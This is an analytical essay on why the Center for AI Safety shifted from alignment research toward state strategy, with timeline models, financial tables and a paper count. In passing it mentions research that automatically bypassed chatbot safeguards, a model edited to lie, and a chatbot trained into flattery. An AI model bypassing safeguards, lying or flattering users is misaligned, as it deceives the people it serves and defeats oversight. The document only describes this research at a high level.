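# What the Center for AI Safety's turn to state strategy implies about AI timelines and the tractability of alignment

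## The Center for AI Safety and the change in its work

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit in San Francisco that works to reduce large-scale risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded it in 2022, while Hendrycks was finishing a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. It began by doing technical research on AI safety and helping other researchers do the same. Since 2023 it has put growing effort into state strategy, meaning work aimed at what governments do: legislation, controls on AI chips, and deterrence between rival states. In November 2026 Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, the computations that produce the most advanced AI models.

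### Two organizations and the people who run them

Hendrycks is still CAIS's executive director. Machine-learning researchers know him for GELU, a small mathematical component of many neural networks, and for MMLU, a widely used knowledge test for language models. According to MATS's *Dan Hendrycks*, a biography from a training program for safety researchers, he also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. He took the xAI post in 2023 for a symbolic $1 salary and no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a conference biography.

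The other senior people joined after CAIS had begun its move into state strategy, so the beliefs behind that move are mostly those of Hendrycks. In June 2026 CAIS created the post of president and gave it to Devin Kim, an early xAI employee who had run the tools and research infrastructure for the later stages of training its Grok models. Kim is in charge of research and organizational strategy, according to the Center for AI Safety's press release *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). The release also introduces the Frontier Security Institute, a new CAIS body in Washington that is to connect AI developers with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. Its head is Isaac "Ike" Harris, who spent 23 years in the US Navy and then advised the secretary of defense on China and technology security. In an undated announcement, CAIS named Josué Estrada, previously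 of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, chief operating officer.

A second organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, does the lobbying. The split follows US tax law. CAIS is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, according to its terms of use (Center for AI Safety, 2025), so donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the law limits how much it may lobby. The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), which may lobby without that limit but whose donors get no such deduction. Its executive director is Varun Krovi, a former chief of staff on Capitol Hill. CAIS dates the Action Fund's launch to 2024, while Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, a profile drawn from tax filings, gives 2023 as the year of formation. The dates are compatible because, according to the profile, the organization spent its early months on its tax status and first funds.

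The two organizations also describe their purposes differently. CAIS speaks of "societal-scale risks". The Action Fund's stated mission is to maintain American leadership in AI and protect against national security threats. Its priorities include domestic chip manufacturing and compute security, which means knowing where high-end AI chips are and keeping them from smugglers and rogue actors. The mission statement mentions neither extinction nor alignment. Advocates choose words to persuade the people they lobby, so this language is weak evidence of what anyone at CAIS privately expects.

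### Alignment, AGI and three related terms

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to earn high ratings from customers, and it learns to flatter them. The training rewarded flattery, though the company didn't want it. Alignment research is the technical work of preventing such mismatches, which matter more as systems become more powerful.

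CAIS usually speaks of "AI safety", which is broader than alignment. Its 2024 competition for new safety tests listed alignment as one of four categories, alongside robustness (reliability under attack or in unusual conditions), monitoring, and safety applications. Much of CAIS's technical work was therefore never alignment research in the narrow sense, and a drift away from technical work in general would not by itself imply a judgment about alignment.

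*A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper by Hendrycks and 30 co-authors, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A chess program that beats every grandmaster but cannot learn bookkeeping is not versatile enough to qualify. People still disagree about what counts as AGI. On the panel where Hendrycks called for his pause, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said that today's models already do. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, so it would far outdo the best virologist at virology and the best chip designer at chip design.

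A person's timelines are their probabilities for when AI with a given ability will exist. Someone who puts the chance of AGI before 2029 at 50% has shorter timelines than someone who puts it at 10%.

Tractability is how much an extra unit of effort on a problem improves the chance of solving it. It is separate from importance, since another hundred researchers might make no progress on a very important problem. For example, inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for working out what someone wants by watching what they do, was once very popular among safety researchers but was later neglected. Hendrycks suggested that low tractability at the time might be the reason.

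### The plan to build a field

CAIS grew out of a theory of change, an account of how an organization expects its work to produce the result it wants. Hendrycks had developed this theory before CAIS existed. In 2021 he and three colleagues published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a list of open research questions for the machine-learning (ML) community. In comments on the paper, Hendrycks explained that there were so many problems that they required "the effort of thousands of researchers", far more than the small circle of people then worried about catastrophe could supply. He wanted more than a third of all ML researchers to work on safety.

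Hendrycks did not expect philosophy to attract academics, so he proposed to win them over with interesting problems and to make safety work a source of prestige. The paper avoided the term "AGI", which he thought would put off most academics, and only hinted at human extinction. It covered problems that already mattered for ordinary systems, such as making a model hold up against inputs designed to fool it. He expected a large enough community to make safety methods cheaper and companies more willing to adopt them, and to produce the many small improvements that a handful of specialists could not.

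CAIS then began supplying what a young academic field lacks, starting with computing power, because experiments on large models cost more than most university groups can pay. In February 2023 it opened a cluster of processors that safety researchers could use for free. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), its review of the year, reported that 70% of the labs answering a user survey said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster. The labs may have answered favorably because CAIS was giving them the service for free, but the difficulty they described was real.

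The Center for AI Safety brought in newcomers with an online introduction to machine-learning safety for students and engineers, and later a textbook for readers from other disciplines. A seven-month fellowship paid a dozen academic philosophers to work on questions such as whether AI systems would seek power. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) records a $1,433,000 grant, recommended by the funder Open Philanthropy, for the fellowship and for a workshop and prizes at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Prizes served the plan directly because they attach money and standing to problems that academics might otherwise overlook. The largest competition, SafeBench, offered $250,000 for new tests of AI safety, in five prizes of $20,000 and three of $50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Work overview*.

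CAIS's researchers meanwhile published the kind of paper they hoped others would write. In 2023 they found an automatic way to bypass the safeguards of leading chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude. In another project they altered a model's internal workings to make it lie or tell the truth.

All of this is slow. It can easily take a decade for a student to take a course, finish a doctorate, publish a method and see a company use it. Hendrycks was already concerned about time in 2021, when he warned that research devoted only to AGI would not win enough of the field "in time". CAIS never proposed to rely on research alone. By the end of 2023 it was telling its supporters that reducing the risk took both research and regulation, that "either one is insufficient on its own", and that both had to come quickly because of "unknown timelines on AI progress". That last phrase expresses uncertainty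 about when dangerous AI will arrive, not a forecast that it will arrive soon.

### From the extinction statement to the call for a pause

CAIS became widely known on May 30, 2023, when it released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

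The statement's brevity helped to get so many rivals to sign, but it also means the statement reveals little about the signatories' views. It gives no date for the danger and takes no position on whether alignment research will succeed. In the press release, Hendrycks said that it was "not too early to put guardrails in place", which is as consistent with long timelines as with short ones.

The Action Fund took shape in the same year, and in 2024 it backed its first bill, California's SB 1047, which would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. It co-sponsored the bill with State Senator Scott Wiener. In July, CAIS and the Action Fund held a formal launch in Washington, with a senator and a congressman as the main speakers. The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) covers the campaign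 and the launch in the same review as a year of technical papers.

On March 5, 2025, Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. The paper treats advanced AI as a matter of national security and proposes ways for states to deter one another from seeking dominance. The Frontier Security Institute followed in June 2026.

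On November 18, 2026, CAIS published the MisAnthropic Statement, an open letter against Anthropic, on the eve of the company's stock market launch. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the letter attacks Anthropic for warning about recursively self-improving AI (systems that build their own more capable successors) while racing to build it first. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the letter had more than 1,000 signatories by November 24. In 2023, CAIS had listed Anthropic's chief executive among the names at the top of its own statement.

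Hendrycks called for the pause the same Wednesday, at the DealBook Summit in New York. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reported that the moderator introduced Hendrycks as someone who had advised several AI companies on safety until hours earlier. Hendrycks said that he used to favor narrow technical rules, that the companies had blocked them for years, and that "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary.

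### What the change might mean

The Center for AI Safety set out to recruit a third of a scientific field, and it now asks governments to stop the field's largest projects. Does this change mean that its leaders expect dangerous AI soon, that they doubt alignment will be ready, both, or neither?

A person can hold either belief without the other. Someone who expects AGI within two years has reason to drop a ten-year plan for solving alignment, even if they are confident it would succeed given the time. Someone else might expect AGI only in 2050 and still turn to treaties, because they think alignment is so hard that no amount of research will solve it by then. Many people who worry about AI hold both beliefs to some degree, and each belief makes the other more pressing.

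The change in CAIS's work may also reflect neither a view about timelines nor one about the tractability of alignment. The academic field may have grown enough to need CAIS less, or political work that was not feasible before may have become so. The reasons Hendrycks gave on the DealBook stage, as Constantin reports them, are largely political. Besides the companies' resistance, he cited that month's midterm elections, which he said had shown how strongly voters feel about AI and had given politicians room to discuss a pause. These reasons explain why he would ask for a pause in November 2026 and not a year earlier, but they don't show how much time he thinks is left.

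Some of the apparent change may also be an addition to the Center for AI Safety's earlier work rather than a turn away from it. The center's home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, still describes it as a "research and field-building nonprofit" and lists technical papers from as recently as May 2026.

The answer matters outside CAIS because donors and others treat its choices as a signal. On its donation page, *Help us mitigate AI risks*, CAIS promises that gifts will increase the number of leading experts who study AI risk. If CAIS's leaders believe the decisive years will be over before new experts finish their training, a donor might do better to fund lobbying. A doctoral student choosing between alignment research and a policy career faces much the same choice, with five years of work at stake.

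Legislators depend on such signals even more, since few of them can judge whether alignment research is going well. CAIS made use of this with its 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which it said was meant to create "common knowledge", among experts and the public, of how many experts took the worst risks seriously. British prime minister Rishi Sunak replied that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully", and the president of the European Commission read the one-sentence statement out in her annual address. A legislator who takes the call for a pause as a forecast of AGI within two years might back emergency measures and neglect institutions that need a decade to build. If the call rests instead on a belief that alignment is beyond reach for the foreseeable future, a short emergency halt would not be enough.

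## What a change of activity can and cannot reveal about belief

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Donors who want to do as much good as possible with limited money often compare problems by three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky devised this framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy, according to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a charity that gives career advice, puts a number on each factor. Importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability becomes the share of the problem that people would solve if they doubled their effort. Neglectedness depends on how much effort already goes in: the less there is, the larger the proportional increase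 from one more worker. Multiplied together, the three give the good that one more worker does:

good done / extra worker = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra worker)

When an organization moves between two ways of reducing the same danger, importance is the same for both, because preventing a catastrophe is worth the same whether alignment research or a treaty does it. That leaves tractability and neglectedness, which are easy to confuse from outside. Suppose that 100 people work on alignment and that doubling their number would solve 10% of the problem. One more person is a 1% increase and solves about 0.1%. If the field grows to 1,000 people and tractability stays the same, one more person solves only about 0.01%. A director who leaves at that point may still think alignment is as tractable as before, since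 the field's growth alone has reduced the value of adding a person by 90%.

### Early work and late work

The framework leaves out time. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Toby Ord asked which work on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, should come early and which late if the danger was decades away. His main reason for waiting was that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what will help, a problem he called nearsightedness. He wrote that someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then find that policy to regulate AI research mattered more.

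Ord weighed this against several reasons to act early. A change of course saves more effort the sooner it comes. People who gain skills or political influence early can use them for longer. Growth compounds, so an hour spent recruiting people to a cause at the start might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has serial depth, meaning that each stage must wait for the one before. Ord was least certain how much serial depth mattered.

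He concluded that field-building is best done early and direct work on the problem late. He thought specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth might have ten times as much. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Among the most eminent researchers, the median date was 2050. He made an exception for early research that would give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream scientists. CAIS's original plan, with its prizes, courses and free computing power, was field-building of this kind.

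According to Ord, an organization should leave field-building for direct work as AGI comes near, so a departure from field-building is some evidence of short timelines. But a move into state strategy could fit either stage. Ord counted political influence among the general-purpose resources worth gathering early, because its holders can later apply it to whatever matters most. By that reasoning, getting to know senators is early work, while campaigning for a particular rule on chip exports is late work.

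Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added a reason to do more direct work at once. If AI comes late, many people will have had time to work on its dangers. If it comes soon, only the people already at work can help. Extra effort has diminishing returns, so an hour counts for more in the scenario where fewer hours go in. He wrote v for the value of a little extra work aimed at each scenario:

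v(soon) / v(later) = [p(soon) / p(later)] × [n(soon) / n(later)] × [r(later) / r(soon)]

Here p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be, and r is the total effort that people will have made before they need a solution. "Soon" meant within 20 years and "later" meant 20 to 70 years away. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the medians for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so extra work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at later AI. In a second model, where work done now attracts more work later, work aimed at later AI was about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early AI. He expected the truth to lie between the two results. The estimates varied so much (from 1.4 to 30 for the last ratio) that one colleague's figures could reverse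 the conclusion drawn from another's.

In his first model, a ratio of 0.22 means that late AI seemed more than four times as likely as early AI, but the model still favored work aimed at early AI. So an organization can sensibly act as though AI will come soon while thinking that it probably won't.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) came closest to comparing research with politics. In its model, a funder divides its money each year between research, savings, and influence over how others develop AI, which includes getting policies passed. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A program searches for the spending schedule with the best overall chance of success, given the user's timelines.

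In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder spent faster when timelines were shorter. It spent about 35% of its capital a year when AGI was expected around 2030 and safety was hard to achieve, compared with less than 10% when AGI was expected around 2050. But it split its spending about evenly between research and influence in every combination of timelines and difficulty. If that is right, a shift from research to influence is poor evidence about timelines, and some other input must have changed. That input could be how well influence can substitute for research. When the two were very poor substitutes, the funder had to buy influence quickly because it started with much less of it. When they were perfect substitutes, nearly all the money went to research, which was cheaper.

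The even split is fragile, though. The model has around 40 inputs, many of which Cook guessed after a few minutes' thought, and according to the paper, other assumptions about diminishing returns could easily shift the balance. Cook guessed that influence loses half its value in 2.8 years, as new companies and competing lobbyists appear, while research loses only about 3% a year. Such a fast decline in influence conflicts with Ord's case for gathering political influence early, which depends on that influence lasting.

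### A small model of the choice

The simple model that follows is this reference's own. Its inputs are illustrations and not estimates of what anyone at CAIS believes.

An organization can put its next unit of effort, say one team for one year, into alignment research or state work. Research takes L years to have an effect, and state work takes M years. If research takes effect before dangerous AI arrives, it has a small chance a of preventing a catastrophe. If state work takes effect in time, it has a chance g of doing so. Work that takes effect too late achieves nothing.

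Dangerous AI arrives at a constant yearly rate, and the organization's median is m years away. The chance that it has still not arrived after t years is then 2^(−t/m). With a median of five years, that chance is 50% after five years and 25% after ten. The two options are worth:

research: a × 2^(−L/m)

state work: g × 2^(−M/m)

State work is the better choice when its value is larger, which rearranges to:

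a/g < 2^((L − M)/m)

The left side compares how much the two kinds of work help if they are ready in time. The right side is a threshold that rises as research becomes slower relative to state work or as AI gets closer.

If L = 6, roughly a doctorate and a year for others to adopt the result, and M = 2, the length of one Congress, the threshold is 1.15 for a median of 20 years, 1.74 for five years and 4 for two. Someone with a 20-year median should stay in research if it is at least 20% more effective than state work, while someone with a two-year median should leave unless it is more than four times as effective. A person who thinks research is 1.5 times as effective switches once their median falls below about 6.8 years. A person who thinks a is less than g chooses state work whatever their timelines, because the threshold stays above 1 as long as research is slower.

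Real forecasts don't have a constant yearly rate. The general threshold is the chance that AI has not arrived after M years, divided by the chance that it has not arrived after L years, but assuming a constant rate gives nearly the same result for two published forecasts. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by the research group Forethought in March 2026, gives a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with about a 10% chance within three years and 20% within five. If state work takes three years and research takes five, the threshold is 0.9/0.8, or 1.13, against 1.12 from the constant rate. *Broad Timelines* also reports a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median was then four years away, with a 28% chance by the end of the current presidential term and 63% by the end of the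 next. If state work finishes by the end of the current term and research by the end of the next, the threshold is 0.72/0.37, or 1.95, against 2 from the constant rate.

A change in timelines affects the threshold more when timelines are already short. Moving the median from 20 years to 18 raises the threshold only from 1.15 to 1.17, while moving the median from four years to two doubles the threshold.

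### A region of beliefs

A switch to state work shows that the rule now favors it given the person's beliefs, but not exactly what those beliefs are or how they changed. Suppose someone has a ten-year median and thinks research is 1.5 times as effective as state work. Their threshold is 1.32, so they do research. They would switch if their median fell to five years. They would also switch, and an outsider would see the same move, if they kept the ten-year median but lowered their estimate of research's effectiveness by 15% or raised their estimate of state work's effectiveness by 15%.

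Economists have long had this difficulty with choices made under uncertainty. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrated it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski worked out the best offers for six hypothetical types of proposer, pairing selfish or fair preferences with one of three beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six types offered exactly half, and two of those four were purely selfish but expected low offers to be refused, so an observer who saw only the offer could not tell whether the proposer cared about fairness or feared refusal.

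The timeline that people act on may not be their median either. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which you think there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. The reasons, partly Cotton-Barratt's, are that fewer people will have worked on the early scenarios and that it is easier to foresee what would help in them. If AI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, the 30th percentile falls at about half the median, so someone who plans for AI in five years may have a median of nearly ten.

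For some people, timelines would hardly affect the choice. Brundage (2022), in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, thought this was usually the case and that the right actions were "mostly insensitive to timeline variations". In the model, he is right about anyone whose ratio of a to g is far from the threshold, and about anyone who thinks research and state work have similar lead times. He has since partly changed his mind because he thinks policymakers rarely act unless they see a situation as urgent.

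### Slow laws, fast research and bought time

The assumption that state work is quicker is disputable. In *AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022), Siméon Campos, writing as simeon_c, held nearly the opposite view. If AGI came before 2030, he thought there was a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect. He argued that politicians wait for voters, and that a large enough shift in public opinion would probably take more than seven years. He advised people with short timelines to work with the AI companies instead, and thought coordinating with governments suited longer timelines.

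Suppose a law takes eight years and research still takes six. The threshold drops below 1, to 0.76 for a five-year median and 0.5 for a two-year median. The person with the two-year median should now stay in research unless state work is more than twice as effective. A move to state work would then be evidence of long timelines, or of great confidence in governments.

Events since 2022 only partly support Campos. Less than six months after his post, a British prime minister publicly responded to CAIS's extinction statement, so political attention came much faster than he expected. Binding law was slower, as the veto of SB 1047 showed. Delaney thinks work on US policy matters on nearly all timelines. The lead time also depends on the measure, since an agency can change an export rule far faster than countries can negotiate a treaty.

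Research may keep some of its value even if AI arrives early. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a post from April 2025, argued that capable AI systems could finish research that people had only begun. Human researchers would then be preparing instructions for those systems, so even a project decades from completion could be worth starting. If unfinished research keeps a quarter of its value in this way, the threshold for a two-year median falls from 4 to 1.45, and someone who thinks research is 1.5 times as effective never switches, however short their timelines.

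| Median arrival | Laws in 2 years, research in 6 | Laws in 8 years, research in 6 | Laws in 2 years, research in 6, AI saves a quarter of unfinished research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.15 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| 5 years | 1.74 | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| 2 years | 4.00 | 0.50 | 1.45 |

*State work is the better choice when a/g is below the figure shown.*

A quarter may be too high. One commenter on the post thought that short timelines still cut the usefulness of long-range research by a factor of about ten, because it takes time away from work on existing systems. Another pointed out that AI companies control most of the computing power and might not use it on research that their leaders don't respect. A third objected that the AI doing the research might be misaligned. These objections are serious for abstract theory, but they have less force against work on methods that companies already use,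 where people can check the results sooner.

The model also treats the two kinds of work as independent, although a law or treaty might delay dangerous AI and give research longer to succeed. Cook and Corlouer left out this effect too, and expected that including it would shift spending towards influence. If the law takes effect before AI arrives, a one-year delay multiplies every research project's chance of finishing in time by 2^(1/m). That is an increase of 41% if the median time until AI arrives is two years, but only 4% if it is 20 years.

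If state work buys time for alignment research, it is more valuable when that research is more likely to succeed. A person may therefore ask governments for a pause because they think the research will succeed if it gets the time.

How much time anyone can buy is uncertain. Replying to Akash's (2022) *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, a commenter named Linch gave a rough estimate that perhaps 300 people worked on alignment and 30,000 on making AI more capable. One more alignment researcher would therefore join a field a hundred times smaller than the one a campaigner would be trying to slow. Linch reasoned that, on average, a person would have to be about a hundred times better at buying time than at alignment research to justify switching. This comparison fits a campaigner who persuades researchers one by one better than it fits legislation, because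 a single law can slow every company it covers.

### Rival explanations and what they predict

Shorter timelines and lost faith in alignment research would lead an organization to drop different things. A director who had come to expect AI within three years would cut slow work of every kind, including student courses and political work such as backing candidates for junior office. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, lists backing such candidates among the activities that yield benefits on longer timelines. The director would keep alignment research that companies could use within a year. A director who had lost faith in alignment would drop both quick and slow alignment research, but might still be willing to begin a 20-year effort to build an international agency.

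If CAIS reduced its research because the work was no longer neglected, universities, companies or other funders would have taken up that work first. CAIS would have dropped the projects that others now covered and kept the ones nobody else wanted. Its leaders would still speak well of the research they had left, and they would look for policy areas where few others were working.

If a political opportunity prompted the move, we would expect it to follow an election or change of government, and effort to slacken when the opportunity passed, even if AI progress was speeding up. Organizations with very different timelines would also move at about the same time. If timelines were the cause, we would expect the move to follow a surprising advance in AI, even in an unfriendly political climate. The two causes are hard to separate in practice because a striking advance alarms voters as well as experts.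 A lack of political opportunity can also push people towards longer plans. Delaney notes that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unlikely to listen has a reason to work on the assumption that AI will come later.

Comparative advantage could outweigh everything in the model. According to 80,000 Hours, the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median person, which is well above a threshold of 1.74 or even 4. Forethought similarly finds that the best timeline to work on depends on what a person has to offer. Short timelines suit experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately, while longer ones suit funders, who need time to spend large sums well. If CAIS's leaders moved because they had unusual access to politicians, colleagues without that access would stay in research, and the leaders would keep urging students to go into research,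 whereas leaders who thought the research futile would tell students to do something else.

Funding might explain the change in CAIS's work even if its beliefs stayed the same. Research projects would end when their funding did, and state work would begin when a donor offered to pay for it. This explanation would fail if CAIS turned down money for research or chose to spend unrestricted gifts on state work.

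CAIS's leaders may never have thought the problem was mainly technical. Forethought distinguishes the risk that AI takes control from dangers that would remain even if it didn't, such as a war between great powers or a coup by a small group with AI's help. Alignment doesn't prevent a coup by the people the AI obeys. If CAIS's leaders had always seen the problem this way, they would have said so before the change and begun state work as soon as they had the staff and contacts for it. They would also continue that work after a breakthrough in alignment, whereas leaders who had turned to governments only because they lacked a technical solution would lose much of their motive.

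Several of these explanations may be true together, and no record of activities is likely to separate them completely. Manski's remedy was to combine people's choices with their stated expectations, expressed as probabilities. For CAIS, its leaders would have to state how likely they think dangerous AI is by given years and how much they think more alignment research would help. Advocates' public statements would still need discounting, and a forecast without a view on research would leave much open. For example, a leader might give a median forecast of five years and then move to state work. If research takes six years to take effect and state work takes two, that leader might think alignment research is futile, or might think it is one and a half times as effective as anything a government could do.

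## Where the money, staff and publications went

If CAIS moved from alignment research to state strategy, its research should have shrunk while its policy work grew. Two other changes could be mistaken for that move. CAIS may have added policy work and kept its research going, or its research may have shifted from developing ways to make models safer to measuring what models do.

CAIS had some interest in policy from the start. Its first tax filing, for 2022, included "promoting safety standards" in its mission, and a year later it listed advocacy as one of its three "pillars of work", alongside research and field-building (Center for AI Safety, 2023).

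### Spending

US nonprofits report their income, spending and best-paid staff each year on a tax return called Form 990, and several websites republish the figures. According to Intellispect's *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc*, CAIS formed in April 2022, raised $6.66 million by December and spent $0.82 million. It paid no outside lobbyists. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists 2023 spending of $2.8 million on the free computing cluster and $1.2 million on field-building, such as courses and workshops. Neither program covers CAIS's own research, so its total spending that year was higher. In 2024 it raised $10.2 million and spent about $7.2 million, according to another Impala profile.

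The Action Fund formed in July 2023 and spent $139,139 that year, more than half of it on its director's pay, according to Intellispect's *Center For Ai Safety Action Fund Inc*. The fund registered as a federal lobbying organization that September. Its spending rose to $2.39 million in 2024, according to Siviq, which, like Intellispect, republishes tax data.

| Year | CAIS raised | CAIS spent | CAIS employees | Action Fund raised | Action Fund spent | Action Fund employees | Action Fund fees to outside lobbyists |
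|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6.66m | $0.82m | 5 | not yet formed | not yet formed | not yet formed | not yet formed |
| 2023 | — | at least $4.0m | — | $0.72m | $0.14m | 2 | $0 |
| 2024 | $10.2m | about $7.2m | — | $3.58m | $2.39m | 4 | $0.50m |
| 2025 | — | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| 2026 | — | — | — | — | — | — | — |

*A dash marks a gap in the published summaries. Tax filings appear after a delay.*

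The Action Fund's share of the two organizations' combined spending rose from at most about 3% in 2023 to about 25% in 2024, when CAIS still spent three times as much as the Action Fund. CAIS's spending in 2024 was nearly nine times its 2022 spending. It is unclear whether CAIS's spending rose between 2023 and 2024, because the $4.0 million figure for 2023 is a minimum.

These shares only roughly separate research from politics. CAIS employed its own policy staff, and the Action Fund's stated programs included policy research. The two bodies also keep separate accounts, so adding their spending together would double-count any money CAIS may have passed to the Action Fund.

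About 73% of the Action Fund's spending in 2024, the year it co-sponsored SB 1047, went to outside firms and contractors. It paid $501,237 for lobbying, $476,914 for legal services and $765,098 for other services. The lobbying figure excludes its own staff's time and does not separate work in Washington from work in California. Still, the breakdown suggests that the Action Fund mostly bought political expertise and did not draw researchers away from their projects.

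Some of this political work was meant to pay for technical work. The Center for AI Safety credits the Action Fund with helping to win $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, the government body then responsible for testing advanced models. It also organized a letter from more than 80 technology organizations asking Congress to fully fund the AI work of the institute's parent agency. Spending on lobbying could therefore have been a way to get more safety research done, by government scientists instead of CAIS's.

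### What donors allowed

Donors may have partly determined how CAIS divided its resources between research and politics. At the end of 2022, CAIS held $5.84 million in net assets, and donors had restricted all but $1,560 of it, so its leaders had little money they could freely redirect. This doesn't prove that donors insisted on research, because restrictions can limit when money is spent as well as what it is spent on.

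CAIS's leaders had more freedom over spending in 2023. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a list of grants compiled from tax filings, records two gifts from Good Ventures that year, totaling $9.2 million, both for general support. CAIS could have spent much of that on policy papers or a larger Washington staff, since the legal limit on its lobbying does not cover policy research. But the cluster was its largest known program that year, which is fairly good evidence that its leaders still wanted to support technical research.

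Some gifts in 2024 were for narrower purposes. OpenAI gave $333,333 for research on AI safety, and Manifold for Charity gave $190,000 for work on removing hazardous knowledge from AI models. CAIS would have had to do this research to honor the gifts even if its leaders had lost interest in it. Grantable's list of grants is a poor guide to how much of CAIS's income came with conditions, because the grants it lists for 2024 add up to only $2.3 million of the $10.2 million that CAIS raised, and it omits the earlier grant for the Philosophy Fellowship.

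The names of the Action Fund's donors are confidential. They gave $3.5 million in 2024, and the organization ended the year with $1.9 million in cash and no restricted net assets. The Action Fund's growth came partly at research's expense if those donors would otherwise have paid for research, but not if they were political donors with no interest in funding laboratories.

### Who did the work

Fewer figures are available for staff than for finances. CAIS reported five employees for 2022. *About us*, an early CAIS page for the Philosophy Fellowship, counted "fourteen employees and collaborators", a broader category. Neither figure is a count of researchers.

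After the executive director, the center's highest-paid person in 2024 was a policy lead, who earned $213,000, according to Lucido's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. Three research engineers earned between $144,000 and $192,000. The research organization therefore had at least one senior policy post by 2024, but pay reflects the market for a skill as well as an employer's priorities, and the salary list covers only a few people.

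Hendrycks was the unpaid president of the Action Fund, and its 2023 and 2024 filings list him as working there five hours a week. CAIS's first filing listed him at 40 hours a week for CAIS. These are round estimates, and his CAIS hours could have gone to strategy papers as well as experiments. Still, they are consistent with the Action Fund being an added political organization that other people mostly ran.

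The choice of Devin Kim as president is also some evidence against a simple retreat from research, since Kim co-wrote two of the technical papers that CAIS released in spring 2026.

### Counting the papers

Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Safety Research* lists 33 papers dated from the start of 2022 to September 28, 2026. It labels 25 of them technical and eight conceptual. Those labels don't separate a new safety method from a new test, so the count below uses a different rule and puts each paper in one class according to its main product:

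- Safety methods are ways to change, inspect or attack a model. Attacks belong here because researchers use them to find weaknesses.
- Measurement covers tests, and studies of what models can do or how they behave. A paper that offers both a test and a method belongs here if its title puts the measuring first.
- Strategy and policy covers analyses of the risks and of what governments, companies or researchers should do about them.
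- Education covers textbooks. The list has none, so the count adds the textbook that CAIS published in December 2024.

| Year | Safety methods | Measurement | Strategy and policy | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2024 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2025 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2026, to September 28 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

*Years follow the Center's own dates. The table leaves out "Eigenism", a 2026 philosophical paper on what survival and self-interest mean for AIs.*

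Strategy papers did not displace CAIS's other research. The most appeared in 2023, when the Action Fund barely existed, and only two have appeared since: *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025 and a 2026 paper on deterring rivals by threatening to turn their AI agents against them. But this count weights every paper equally. *Superintelligence Strategy* has three authors, while the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test of how much paid remote work AI can do, has 47. The strategy paper needed no large experiment, yet it did far more to change what outsiders thought CAIS was for, so public attention is a bad measure of where an organization's labor goes.

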